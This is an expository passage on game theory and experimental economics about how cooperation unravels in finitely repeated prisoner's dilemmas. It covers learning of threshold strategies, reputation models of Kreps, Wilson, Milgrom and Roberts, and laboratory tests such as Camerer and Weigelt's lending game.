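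Embrey and colleagues attribute the first change to students gradually adopting threshold strategies. Early in the experiment, many students defected, went back to cooperating and then defected again, which a threshold strategy rules out. In the eight-round easy game, the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first supergame to 89% in the last.

Suppose a student plans to defect from round 5, but in each of the first four rounds she has a 20% chance of defecting by mistake or to see what happens. If her partner doesn't defect first, her first defection comes in round 3.4 on average. With practice she stops defecting early in these ways, and she decides to defect from round 4 instead. Her average first defection is now in round 4, so by the usual measure she has become more patient, even though she plans to defect earlier than before.

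The last round in which a player cooperates gives a better indication. A player who follows a threshold strategy first defects immediately after the last cooperation, but for a player who is still experimenting, the two can be several rounds apart. In the eight-round easy game they started far apart and drew together, as the first defection moved later at the start of the experiment and the last cooperation moved earlier. The last cooperation also moved earlier in the other three games.

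Embrey and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the older data. In every earlier experiment with eight or ten rounds, less than half of play fitted a threshold strategy in the first supergame. By the last supergame, more than three quarters did, except in the experiment that had only two supergames. In the two experiments with twenty supergames of ten rounds each, people quickly stopped cooperating in the last round. Cooperation in earlier rounds rose at first, then fell once people had mostly stopped cooperating in the following round. First-round cooperation was still rising when these experiments ended.

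The length of an experiment can affect the conclusions people draw from it. In the eight-round easy game, students cooperated in 48% of all rounds in the first supergame, 61% in the eighth and 52% in the thirtieth. If the experiment had ended after eight supergames, as Friedman and Oprea's did for each set of payoffs, cooperation would have seemed to increase with practice.

Experiments with the centipede game fit this explanation. Stopping ends the game, so every plan is already a kind of threshold strategy and nobody has to learn to use one. Most people learn to stop earlier as they gain experience, without first going through a phase of stopping later. But they stay far from the theoretical solution, which is to stop at the first move. In a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, fewer than 10% of players did this even after ten games.

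The evidence is less clear for the eight-round difficult game, where only 65% of play fitted a threshold strategy by the end and the students' first-round cooperation had risen. In all four games, cooperation had clearly begun to unravel in the final rounds, but this had substantially reduced first-round cooperation only in the four-round difficult game.

### Why people are slow to defect earlier

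The payoffs explain some of the delay. Suppose both players have cooperated so far, and one is deciding whether to defect in round k or wait until round k + 1. The payoff from each choice depends on when the partner plans to defect.

| Partner plans to defect first | Effect of waiting one more round |
|---|---|
| In round k | Player loses ℓ |
| In round k + 1 | Player loses g |
| Later than that | Player gains 1 |

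Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to defect in round k or round k + 1, and let q be the chance that the partner defects in one of the two. Waiting is better if q is below about 45% in the easy game, or below about 26% in the difficult game. Less suspicion is therefore enough to make someone defect in the difficult game, and each person who defects gives future partners more reason to be suspicious.

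Players in the eight-round easy game also lose little by making mistakes. Embrey and colleagues estimated how well each strategy would have done against the students in their experiment. The best round to start defecting was 7 or 8 in the first supergame, and 5 or 6 by the last. Many students waited longer but lost little, and a small loss spread over an hour of play is easy to miss. In the eight-round difficult game, always defecting was best throughout.

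People also overestimate how long their partners will cooperate. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had 158 people play the same eight-round easy game. From the fifth supergame on, they asked each player in every round how likely the partner was to cooperate, and paid for accuracy. The answers were accurate for most of the game. In the later supergames, when both players had cooperated throughout, the average answer for round 6 was within one percentage point of the actual cooperation rate, but for round 7 it was 13 points too high. Players foresaw only about 60% of the drop in cooperation between those two rounds.

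The players knew that the end mattered. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance of an eighth below 60% on average, while people playing a version with a random ending put it above 95%. They were still slightly too hopeful, which in this game is enough to make waiting to defect look worthwhile. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the players had beliefs that would lead them to cooperate more than was best against the people they faced. Their beliefs were moving in the right direction, but behaviour kept changing too, and their beliefs did not catch up with it in the 11 to 13 supergames they played.

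People's conversations also suggest that they work out the end-game one step at a time. In an experiment that John Kagel and Peter McGee published in 2016, teams of two discussed each choice before making it. They defected earlier than individuals did, and cooperation unravelled faster. In their discussions, they tried to guess when the other team would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but they did not consider that the other team might be planning the same thing. The teams applied the m − 1 calculation once, and found out only in the next supergame that they had been too slow.

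If people learn from results, obscuring the results should slow their learning. Bereby-Meyer and Roth tested this by adding chance to the payoffs while keeping the averages the same. With practice, players still came to cooperate more in the early rounds and less in the late ones, but the changes were weaker.

### A thousand simulated supergames

Thirty supergames were too few to show whether unravelling would eventually reach round 1, so Embrey and colleagues modelled how each student learned and used the model to simulate much longer experiments.

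In the model, a player gives a weight to each strategy her partner might use. These are all the threshold strategies, tit-for-tat, and a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting. After each supergame, she multiplies the old weights by θ, which sets how much past experience counts, and adds 1 to the weight of the strategy that best fits what her partner just did. She then works out the expected payoff u of each strategy she could play and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(u/λ). She nearly always picks the best strategy when λ is small and chooses almost at random when it is large. She also makes errors in carrying out her chosen strategy, which may become rarer with practice.

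Embrey and colleagues fitted the model to each student separately. They then drew groups of 14 simulated students at random and had them play 1,000 supergames, repeating this 100,000 times for each of the four games.

In three of the games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the eight-round easy game, it was still falling after 1,000 supergames, but so slowly that first-round cooperation remained above 80%. Cooperation had fallen much more in later rounds, to about 20% in round 4, 9% in round 5 and 1% in round 8.

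Embrey and colleagues also used the simulations to separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of who was playing. When they gave simulated students from the eight-round easy game the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 supergames. When they gave simulated students from the difficult game the easy payoffs, cooperation unravelled only slowly. Removing the most cooperative students from the easy game made cooperation decline only somewhat faster. According to the model, the payoffs account for most of the difference in how fast cooperation declined in the two games.

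In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) ran computer simulations of evolution in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation eventually died out, but partial cooperation could last for long periods first. Nachbar also showed that cooperation lasted in Axelrod's best-known simulation because of the strategies Axelrod had allowed. With that restricted set, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium and mutual defection was not.

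Embrey and colleagues made a similar choice in their model, but it works in the other direction. When a partner's moves fit both a threshold strategy and tit-for-tat, the simulated player always counts them as a threshold strategy. Once everyone has settled on threshold strategies, players therefore cannot come to believe that others are using tit-for-tat, so cooperation cannot revive that way. In the difficult eight-round game, noticeably more cooperation survives if players never stop making errors, though still less than 30%.

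The simulations also assume that people will keep learning for a thousand supergames the way they did in the first twenty or thirty. Someone who has watched cooperation shrink for weeks might give up on it, or might decide that trying to defect first isn't worth it. Embrey and colleagues acknowledge that the decline could stop before cooperation reaches zero. And in the experiment that Mao and colleagues ran over twenty weekdays, the first defection stopped coming earlier after about a week.

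## How doubt about a partner's type makes cooperation pay until near the end

Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational. Kreps and colleagues gave one player a small doubt about this and kept the proof's other assumptions. They found that in a long enough game, two self-interested players will cooperate until near the end and then defect. Most students in the eight-round easy game at New York University eventually played roughly this way.

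### Imitating a committed player

Suppose Ruth and Carl play the prisoner's dilemma for H rounds. Ruth is either a committed type, who can only play tit-for-tat, or an opportunistic type, who cooperates only while it raises her own total payoff. She knows her type, but Carl knows only that she is committed with probability ε. Carl is opportunistic, and both of them know it.

Carl can find out at little risk whether Ruth will cooperate by playing grim trigger. He earns 1 in every round if she is committed and loses at most ℓ in total if she isn't. With ε = 0.01, ℓ = 1 and a thousand rounds to play, he expects at least 0.01 × 1,000 − 1 = 9 points from this plan, whereas two players who defect throughout earn nothing.

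An opportunistic Ruth can profit from Carl's doubt by acting as if she were committed, and Kreps and colleagues proved that she will do so while enough rounds remain. They looked for *sequential equilibria*, in which each player follows the best available plan from every point onward, given beliefs updated from the partner's moves by the rules of probability. Ruth's reputation, q, is the probability that Carl currently gives to her being committed, and it starts at ε.

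If it becomes common knowledge that Ruth is opportunistic, backward induction applies to the remaining rounds, so both players defect and earn 0 in each one.

A tit-for-tat player always copies Carl's last move, so Ruth reveals that she is opportunistic if she does anything else, even if she cooperates in the round after he defects. By cooperating then, she would also give up the higher payoff from defecting and gain nothing for it later. So after Carl defects, both types of Ruth defect.

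With n rounds left, Carl's plan gives him n if Ruth is committed and at least −ℓ if she isn't, so his expected total is at least qn − ℓ. If he defected in the previous round, Ruth is about to retaliate. He can cooperate through that round, losing ℓ, and then start the plan, so his expected total is at least q(n − 1) − 2ℓ.

Ruth's minimum follows from Carl's. If she imitates tit-for-tat, their totals never differ by more than 1 + g + ℓ, because Carl can't exploit her a second time without first letting her exploit him. Carl also does at least as well when she imitates tit-for-tat as when she follows her equilibrium plan, so his minimum still holds. An opportunistic Ruth can therefore get at least q(n − 1) − 3ℓ − (1 + g).

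Now suppose Carl has just cooperated, n rounds remain, and Ruth is thinking of defecting.

| Ruth's choice | Payoff in this round | Payoff in all later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | At most 1 + g | 0 |
| Cooperate | At least −ℓ | At least q(n − 2) − 3ℓ − (1 + g) |

Cooperating is better if q(n − 2) > 2(1 + g) + 4ℓ, or equivalently if n > 2 + (2(1 + g) + 4ℓ)/q. While that many rounds remain, both types of Ruth behave identically, so Carl learns nothing by watching her and q stays at ε.

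Carl might still defect himself. If he does so once and then returns to cooperating, he earns 1 + g and then −ℓ, instead of 1 and 1. He loses 1 + ℓ − g, which is positive under the usual assumption that g < 1 + ℓ. Each further round of defection lowers his payoff by another 1. If he defected in too many rounds, he would do better by cooperating throughout. So in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on g, ℓ and ε but not on H.

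This doesn't yet show that the defections come at the end. Kreps and colleagues therefore set aside any equilibrium that the players could replace with another that is better for one of them and no worse for the other. An equilibrium with an early defection fails this test, because the players could leave out the defection and carry on as if it had never happened. In the equilibria that pass, nobody defects while more than

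1 + (2(1 + g) + 4ℓ + 2ε)/ε

rounds remain.

### How near the end is

With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, the bound for any H is 73 rounds if ε is 0.1 and 703 rounds if ε is 0.01. If Carl thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that Ruth is committed, they cooperate in at least the first 27 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 9,927 rounds of a 10,000-round game.

The bound does not restrict play in a ten-round game, the length most experimenters use. But Kreps and colleagues call it loose. In their example, Carl is certain that Ruth is committed (ε = 1), and the formula allows defection in any of the last ten rounds, although he should defect only in the last one. They did not work out how play goes in the final rounds, because it is very complicated.

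The game is easier to solve if Ruth sees Carl's move in each round before choosing her own. Cox, Jones and colleagues solved this version in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), for payoffs with g ≈ 1.67 and ℓ ≈ 1.33. In the last round, an opportunistic Ruth will defect, so Carl cooperates only if q is at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ), which is 4/7. With more rounds left, a lower q is enough, because even an opportunistic Ruth may cooperate to protect her reputation. Each additional round multiplies the q he needs by 4/7.

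| Rounds left | Lowest q at which Carl will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

If Carl starts a ten-round game with ε = 0.1, both players are certain to cooperate in the first five rounds. After that, an opportunistic Ruth starts to defect with some probability, and her reputation rises each time she cooperates. For the same payoffs and the same ε, the 1982 bound does not guarantee any cooperation in games of fewer than 110 rounds. The two versions of the game differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that a modest doubt can support cooperation in games as short as those played in laboratory experiments.

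### Doubts about what the other player knows

Carl and Ruth will cooperate even if he knows that she is opportunistic, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She will play tit-for-tat until near the end, hoping to deceive him, and he will act as if she had succeeded because he also earns more while the cooperation lasts.

Now suppose Carl knows that Ruth is opportunistic, and Ruth knows that he knows, but Carl isn't sure that she does. She imitates tit-for-tat although she has no hope of deceiving him. He cooperates because, as far as he can tell, she may think he is deceived. Kreps and colleagues point out that one can keep adding levels of knowledge like this. Their main result holds as long as it is not common knowledge that Ruth is opportunistic, so two opportunistic people can each know that the other is opportunistic and still cooperate for most of a long game.

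How long the game must be for cooperation to pay depends on the level at which the players become unsure about each other, because the induction needs one more level of knowledge for each earlier round. If they are unsure only at the twentieth level, for example, the induction still works for a ten-round game, and they defect in every round.

### Doubts about payoffs

Ruth's commitment to tit-for-tat is unusual, because no set of single-round payoffs, added up over the game, would make a person always copy her partner's last move. Kreps and colleagues therefore also considered the more ordinary possibility that some people enjoy mutual cooperation. For such people g is negative, which means they prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one.

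If Ruth and Carl each think there is a small chance that the other is such a person, the game has an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects, the other takes it as proof that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both defect from then on.

This only works if each player is unsure of the other's type. Suppose Ruth may enjoy mutual cooperation, but both players know that Carl doesn't. Carl will defect in the last round whatever happens. Ruth would enjoy cooperating only if he cooperated too, so she also defects. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

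Even when both players have this doubt about each other, they may not cooperate. Two people who enjoy mutual cooperation, and know this about each other, will still both defect if each expects the other to. The game therefore also has equilibria without lasting cooperation. Doubt about whether Ruth is committed to tit-for-tat has a stronger effect, because it limits the amount of defection in every sequential equilibrium.

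Kahn and Murnighan tested such doubts in an experiment published in 1993. They gave some players payoffs that did not make defection the dominant action. Cox and colleagues report that these players cooperated more when they were uncertain about their opponents' payoffs.

### The choice of committed type

The 1982 result depends heavily on assuming that a committed Ruth plays tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that a theorist can obtain almost any outcome by assuming a different committed type, however small its probability.

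Suppose g = 0.5 and ℓ = 1, and consider an arrangement in which Carl always cooperates while Ruth defects in every third round and cooperates in the others. On average, Ruth earns (1 + 1 + 1.5)/3 ≈ 1.17 per round and Carl earns (1 + 1 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Suppose each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is bound to follow this arrangement until either player breaks it, and to defect forever after that. If the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which opportunistic players follow the arrangement until near the end. Carl lets Ruth exploit him in every third round because he would earn nothing if he refused.

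One can do the same for any pattern of play that gives both players an average payoff above 0. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to two-player games in general, provided each player gets more than the lowest payoff the other could hold them to. Game theorists had already found the same range of equilibrium outcomes in games repeated forever. So we cannot predict cooperation, or even equal treatment, from doubt about a partner's type alone.

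Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that theorists can still choose between outcomes by asking how plausible the committed types behind them are. Tit-for-tat is a plausible type, which Kreps and colleagues describe as simple and natural, and they mention its success in Axelrod's tournament. By contrast, few people would expect a partner committed to accepting exploitation in every third round. This is a reasonable defence of the 1982 model, but it makes the model's prediction depend on which rules of behaviour people expect others to follow.

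Kreps raised a different objection, to the proof of the general theorem. At one stage of that proof, a player who breaks the committed type's rule convinces the partner that he is committed. This seems backwards, since opportunistic players have more reason to break the rule. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledged that the theorem fails if the partner draws the opposite conclusion, and they changed the committed type so that it occasionally breaks the rule at random during that stage. Only committed players then break it, so the partner's conclusion is correct. This repairs the proof but makes the committed type even more artificial. The example of Ruth and Carl doesn't need the repair, because a player who breaks the arrangement there reveals that he is opportunistic.

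### Changing the chance of a committed partner

The model implies that people should cooperate more when they think a tit-for-tat partner is more likely. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) by sometimes replacing the human partner with a computer programmed to play tit-for-tat. They used payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0, which give g ≈ 1.67 and ℓ ≈ 1.33. Subjects in all four groups made 200 choices.

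| Group | What subjects played | Chance of a tit-for-tat computer |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 20 supergames of ten rounds | None |
| Computer50 | 20 supergames of ten rounds | 50% |
| Computer0 | 20 supergames of ten rounds | 0.1% |
| Strangers | 200 single rounds, with changing partners | None |

In almost every round, the Computer50 group cooperated most, followed by Partners, Computer0 and Strangers. Embrey and colleagues report that Partners and Computer0 did not differ significantly, but that both cooperated significantly less than Computer50 and significantly more than Strangers. By the end of the experiment, more than 60% of subjects in each of the three groups with ten-round games cooperated in the first round. Cooperation stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and fell below 10% in the last. Among Strangers, it was below 30% in the final ten rounds.

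Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputation model predicts behaviour well. Their results show that people respond to the chance of meeting a committed partner, but they are weaker evidence that opportunistic players imitate one. Suppose a subject in the Computer50 group expected every human partner to defect in all ten rounds. By playing grim trigger, she would earn 10 against the computer and lose 1.33 against a human, for an average of about 4.3. By always defecting, she would earn 2.67 against the computer and nothing against a human, for an average of about 1.3. She would therefore have had good reason to cooperate early even if no human was imitating tit-for-tat.

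The comparison between Partners and Strangers avoids this problem, since neither group ever met a computer. It shows that people cooperate more when they will meet the same partner again, although many other theories predict this too. The lack of a clear difference between Partners and Computer0 is easy to explain if people already suspect that some of their partners are committed, because an additional chance of one in a thousand would hardly matter. The experiment was also small and used a single set of payoffs.

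The suspicion that a partner is altruistic may also be correct. Subjects paired with strangers kept cooperating at a steady rate through 200 single-round games, even though they could not build a reputation with any partner. Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2007) estimate in *Altruism in Experiments* that about 20% of subjects would need to be altruistic to explain the results.

Group averages can resemble the model's predictions even if few individuals behave as it describes. Cooper and three colleagues examined individual play in their ten-round games and found that only 25% of subjects acted consistently with reputation building. Cooperation was also higher than the model predicts and followed a different path over the ten rounds.

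### Revealing players' records

Cox and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the doubt and checking whether cooperation disappeared too. They recruited 264 students at Ohio State University and used the version of the game in which one player moves first. First movers were in Carl's position and second movers in Ruth's. The study used Andreoni and Miller's payoffs.

Everyone played five ten-round supergames, each with a new partner. The students knew that a second experiment would follow, but not what it would involve. They then learned that they would play five more supergames with new partners, and that some of them would see records of how their partners had played in the first five. Because second movers didn't know this during the first five, they had no reason to cooperate for the sake of their records.

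In the open-record sessions, each player saw the other's full record. In the control sessions, only the second mover saw the partner's record, so an opportunistic second mover could still pass as committed.

Second movers chose a response to each possible move before learning the first mover's actual choice. Cox and colleagues could therefore tell whether a second mover would have returned cooperation, even when the first mover defected.

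In the open-record sessions, 38 of the 67 second movers had mostly played in ways that a tit-for-tat player would not. Of these, 26 had typically defected the first time their partner cooperated, and the other 12 had typically cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the supergame. Under the 1982 model, first movers should refuse to cooperate with any of these 38, so cooperation should be lower than in the control sessions.

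| | First five supergames | Second five supergames |
|---|---|---|
| First movers who cooperated, control | 43.2% | 53.4% |
| First movers who cooperated, open records | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Second movers willing to return cooperation, control | 56.4% | 67.5% |
| Second movers willing to return cooperation, open records | 57.0% | 73.1% |

Cooperation was higher with open records than in the control sessions, so there is no sign of the predicted fall. But the differences are too small to establish that open records increase cooperation (the two-sided p-values are 0.13 and 0.14).

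Second movers also did not give up on cooperating once their records were public. Of the 38 with opportunistic records, only ten usually defected at the first opportunity in the second five supergames, a proportion similar to the 11 of 37 in the control sessions. None of the 12 who had cooperated for a while before defecting switched to defecting at the first opportunity.

Among first movers who had usually defected in the first round, 19 of 26 usually cooperated in that round once they could see their partners' records, compared with 10 of 31 in the control sessions.

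The more trusting first movers cooperated much less at the start with partners who had usually defected immediately. When their partner's record showed cooperation followed by defection, they were the first to defect in 68% of supergames, compared with 42% in the control sessions. They seem to have used the record to guess when the partner would defect, and then defected before that.

### Guessing when a partner will stop

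Cox and colleagues explain these results with a simpler model. Each player plans to play tit-for-tat until some round and then defect, and guesses when the partner will do the same. The player revises this guess during the game and picks the best round to start defecting, without asking whether the partner's plan makes sense. If players think their partner is equally likely to start defecting in any round, the model predicts cooperation until the second-to-last round.

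In this model, a partner's opportunistic record can increase cooperation. Suppose a first mover expects her partner to defect immediately, but then sees that he usually cooperated for six rounds before defecting. She now knows that he isn't committed to tit-for-tat, which should end all cooperation according to the 1982 model, but also that she can probably gain from cooperating for several rounds. Even people who usually defected at once had sometimes cooperated, which may explain why reluctant first movers cooperated with them too.

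Kagel and McGee recorded team discussions in which players guessed when their opponents would defect, which fits this explanation. They found no evidence that the teams thought about their opponents' beliefs or tried to pass as a committed type.

Reputation could still explain some of the cooperation in the experiment by Cox and colleagues. Players could learn from open records that a second mover was opportunistic, but many first movers had done nothing to show that they were. A second mover who thought his partner might be committed to tit-for-tat had reason to return her cooperation in round 9, so that she would cooperate again in round 10. Some students may also have wanted to be fair to partners who had treated others well. Cox and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that fairness would not explain why reluctant first movers became more willing to cooperate with people who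 had usually defected.

Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem shows that a theorist can find a committed type to fit almost any pattern of play, so fitting a type to the students' play does little to support the reputation model without separate evidence of which types people expect to meet. For example, a supporter of the model could argue that the students had a different committed type in mind, such as someone who always cooperates until round 8 and then defects. A record of late defection would then strengthen a reputation instead of destroying it.

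## One player with a reputation facing a series of partners

Ruth and Carl meet in every round, but a shop or a borrower usually deals with a series of people, each of whom can find out how the earlier ones fared. Two papers in the same 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* analysed this case. Each proposed an explanation for why a rational firm might threaten price wars in Selten's chain-store game, where backward induction rules them out.

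### A chain that might enjoy price wars

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed Selten's game only by making competitors think there is a small probability ε that the chain prefers a price war to sharing a market. Such a chain always fights. An ordinary chain loses by fighting, but it may fight anyway so that later competitors will think it prefers price wars.

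With Selten's payoffs, a competitor gains 1 by entering if the chain shares and loses 1 if it fights, so he enters only if he thinks sharing is at least as likely as a fight. Kreps and Wilson's solution then implies that a competitor with n towns left, including his own, stays out if the probability that the chain likes price wars is above (1/2)ⁿ. If this probability starts at ε = 0.1, the first 17 of the 20 competitors stay out, which matches the 17 towns in which Selten's imaginary manager planned to fight. If ε is 0.001, the first 11 still stay out.

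In the 18th town the competitor enters, and an ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3. If it shares the market, everyone knows it is an ordinary chain, and the last two competitors enter too.

An ordinary chain must also care enough about future profit to resist entry. With these payoffs, it gives in to the first entrant if it values profit in the next town at less than 40% of the same profit in the present one.

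Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same result by giving competitors a different doubt. In their model the chain certainly loses money on every price war, but competitors think it might follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Without some such doubt, a competitor who had watched the chain fight in 19 towns would still be sure that it would share the market in his own, because he would have no reason to expect the pattern to continue.

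Milgrom and Roberts also let ordinary chains differ in how much a price war costs them. Each chain then knows what it will do, and only its competitors are unsure. "An ordinary chain fights with probability 1/3" can therefore mean that about a third of ordinary chains fight, without any manager choosing at random.

As the doubt in Milgrom and Roberts's model shrinks towards zero, price wars almost disappear, yet the threat of one still keeps competitors out. This makes the theory hard to check against real markets, because a successful reputation leaves few price wars to observe. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used against new rivals early in the twentieth century, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter anyone else.

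Kreps and Wilson's solution is not the only equilibrium. Suppose two towns remain and competitors think there is a 2/3 chance that the chain enjoys price wars. In another equilibrium, the first competitor enters and even a chain that enjoys price wars shares the market, because the second competitor would take a fight as a sign that the chain does not enjoy them. Kreps and Wilson exclude such beliefs as implausible. If fighting never makes competitors think the chain is less likely to enjoy price wars, their solution is the only equilibrium, except at a few borderline values of ε.

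They also considered a single competitor who can enter repeatedly, and who may himself be the kind that enters whatever happens. Both sides then have a reputation to protect. Each keeps up a costly fight in the hope that the other will give in first, and at any moment each is likely to hold out for one more round.

### The same model as a lending game

The argument is easier to follow, and closer to the prisoner's dilemma, if the reputation is for keeping promises. Suppose one borrower meets a new lender in each of H rounds, and every lender sees the whole record. A lender gets 0 by refusing, 1 if the borrower repays and −ℓ if she defaults. He therefore lends if he thinks the probability of repayment is at least

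τ = ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

The borrower gets 0 without a loan, 1 by repaying and 1 + g by defaulting. A committed borrower always repays. As before, ε is the initial probability that she is committed, and q is her current reputation.

With one round left, an opportunist defaults, so the lender lends only if q is at least τ.

With two rounds left, an opportunist has a reason to repay only if repaying can get her the last loan, which requires a reputation of at least τ. Let R be the lender's estimate of the probability that the borrower repays now. A committed borrower always repays, so by Bayes' rule a repayment raises the borrower's reputation from q to q/R. For this to equal τ, R must be q/τ. The current lender lends if R is at least τ, that is, if q is at least τ².

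The same step works for any n. The next lender needs a reputation of τⁿ⁻¹, so R is q/τⁿ⁻¹, and the present lender lends if q is at least τⁿ. (In the game that Cox and colleagues solved, τ is 4/7, which is why each extra round there multiplied the required reputation by 4/7.)

If q is already above τⁿ⁻¹, the next lender will lend without any further reassurance, and an opportunist repays for certain. If q is below that, she can neither always repay nor always default. If opportunists always repaid, a repayment would leave q too low for the next loan, so repaying would be pointless. If they always defaulted, one repayment would prove that a borrower was committed, and an opportunist would do better by repaying. She therefore repays with a probability in between, which is

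r = q(1 − τⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − q)τⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose there are ten rounds, with ℓ = 1 and g = 1, so τ is 1/2 and the borrower gets 2 by defaulting. Let ε be 0.1. The table assumes the borrower has received and repaid every loan so far.

| Round | Rounds left | Reputation needed | Reputation | Chance of a loan | Chance that an opportunist repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 9 to 6 | 0.002 to 0.016 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
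| 6 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

From round 8 on, the borrower's reputation only just meets each lender's requirement, so he does equally well by lending or refusing. He lends half the time because that makes repaying and defaulting equally good for an opportunist. In round 9, for example, she gets 2 by defaulting. If she repays, she gets 1 now and a 50% chance of 2 in round 10, for an expected total of 2. If a lender refuses, she cannot improve her reputation that round, while the reputation she needs doubles, so nobody lends to her again.

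An opportunist expects 8 points from the whole game. She earns 6 in the first six rounds, and in round 7 she can take 2 by defaulting or expect 2 more by continuing to repay. If the lenders had been certain she was an opportunist, she would have earned nothing.

### What six perfect rounds reveal

After six repayments in a row, the lenders still think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the borrower is committed. This follows from Bayes' rule. If a committed borrower takes some action with probability c and an opportunist takes it with probability r, a lender who sees it should change q to

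qc / (qc + (1 − q)r).

If both types of borrower are equally likely to take an action, c and r are equal, so they cancel and leave q. Lenders then learn nothing about the borrower's type from seeing the action, however many times they see it.

Imagine a hundred borrowers, ten of them committed, and suppose for simplicity that all of them are offered every loan until they default.

| | Committed borrowers with a perfect record | Opportunists with a perfect record | Share who are committed |
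|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After round 6 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After round 7 | 10 | 70 | 12.5% |
| After round 8 | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| After round 9 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After round 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

Lenders can begin to tell committed borrowers from opportunists only in the last four rounds, so a longer record would not help. In a game of 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs, opportunists always repay in the first 996, and a borrower who has repaid 996 times is still only 10% likely to be committed.

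A lender who overlooked the borrower's incentives could badly misjudge her. Suppose he thinks that committed borrowers always repay and that opportunists have a 50% chance of repaying in each round. After six repayments, he would put the probability that she is committed at 88%.

The lenders in the model are still right to lend in round 7, since 80 of the 100 borrowers will repay. They are confident because they know that opportunists have a reason to protect their reputations while later rounds remain, and they will lose that confidence once there are no later rounds.

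A repayment is informative only in a round tempting enough that some opportunists would default. Here the immediate gain from defaulting is the same in every round, and the temptation grows because fewer loans remain to be lost. (A sudden rise in the stakes could have a similar effect.)

The early rounds are completely uninformative only because every opportunist in the model works out that she should repay. Real people are sometimes impatient or careless. If 5% of opportunists defaulted in each of the first six rounds, six repayments would raise the borrower's reputation from 10% to about 13%, while a single repayment in round 9 raises it from 25% to 50%.

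### Lending games in the laboratory

People seem unlikely to choose such finely balanced probabilities. To test whether they come close, Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play an eight-round lending game many times. The experimenters gave some borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice, so that they would act as the committed type. The lenders knew how common these borrowers were, but not whether they were facing one. In sessions where a third of the borrowers were of this type, the payoffs were as follows.

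| | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Borrower who prefers to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan and repayment | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan and default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A lender gains 30 if the borrower repays and loses 110 if she defaults, so τ is 110/140, or about 0.79. With ε at one third, ordinary borrowers should always repay in the first three rounds. In rounds four to eight, those who receive a loan should repay with probabilities of about 0.81, 0.65, 0.58, 0.44 and 0.

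With practice, people came to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Lenders learned to lend in the early rounds and seldom lent in the last two. Ordinary borrowers rarely defaulted early and usually defaulted in rounds 7 and 8 if they got the chance. However, they repaid for longer and more often than the theory predicts.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the difference with a "homemade" prior. The lenders may have suspected that some borrowers would repay even though defaulting earned them more. A probability of 0.17 fitted the data. Cox and colleagues describe this as the share of ordinary borrowers whom lenders expected to prefer repaying. On that reading, ε would rise from 0.33 to about 0.45, and ordinary borrowers should repay for certain in the first four rounds instead of the first three.

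An extra number chosen to fit the data will usually improve the fit, so Camerer and Weigelt tested theirs, a homemade prior of 0.17, on new data. They ran sessions in which every borrower had ordinary payoffs. If the lenders took those payoffs at face value, there should have been no lending. Cox and colleagues report that behaviour came surprisingly close to the prediction based on the homemade prior.

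The theory did worse when other experimenters changed the payoffs. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results to Camerer and Weigelt's when they used the same payoffs. They then changed what borrowers could earn, and here the theory makes an odd prediction. In the late rounds, lenders must lend just often enough to keep an opportunist undecided between defaulting and repaying. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, that probability is

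(150 − 60)/(150 − 10) ≈ 0.64.

If defaulting paid 200 instead of 150, the probability of lending would rise to about 0.74. Lenders should therefore lend more often when borrowers have more to gain by cheating them. The borrowers' chance of repaying in those rounds should not change, because it depends only on the lenders' payoffs and beliefs.

Ochs and Neral found that people responded systematically to the new payoffs, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Adding a homemade prior to the theory cannot explain this. Camerer and Weigelt's estimate of the prior also differed from estimates based on Ochs and Neral's data.

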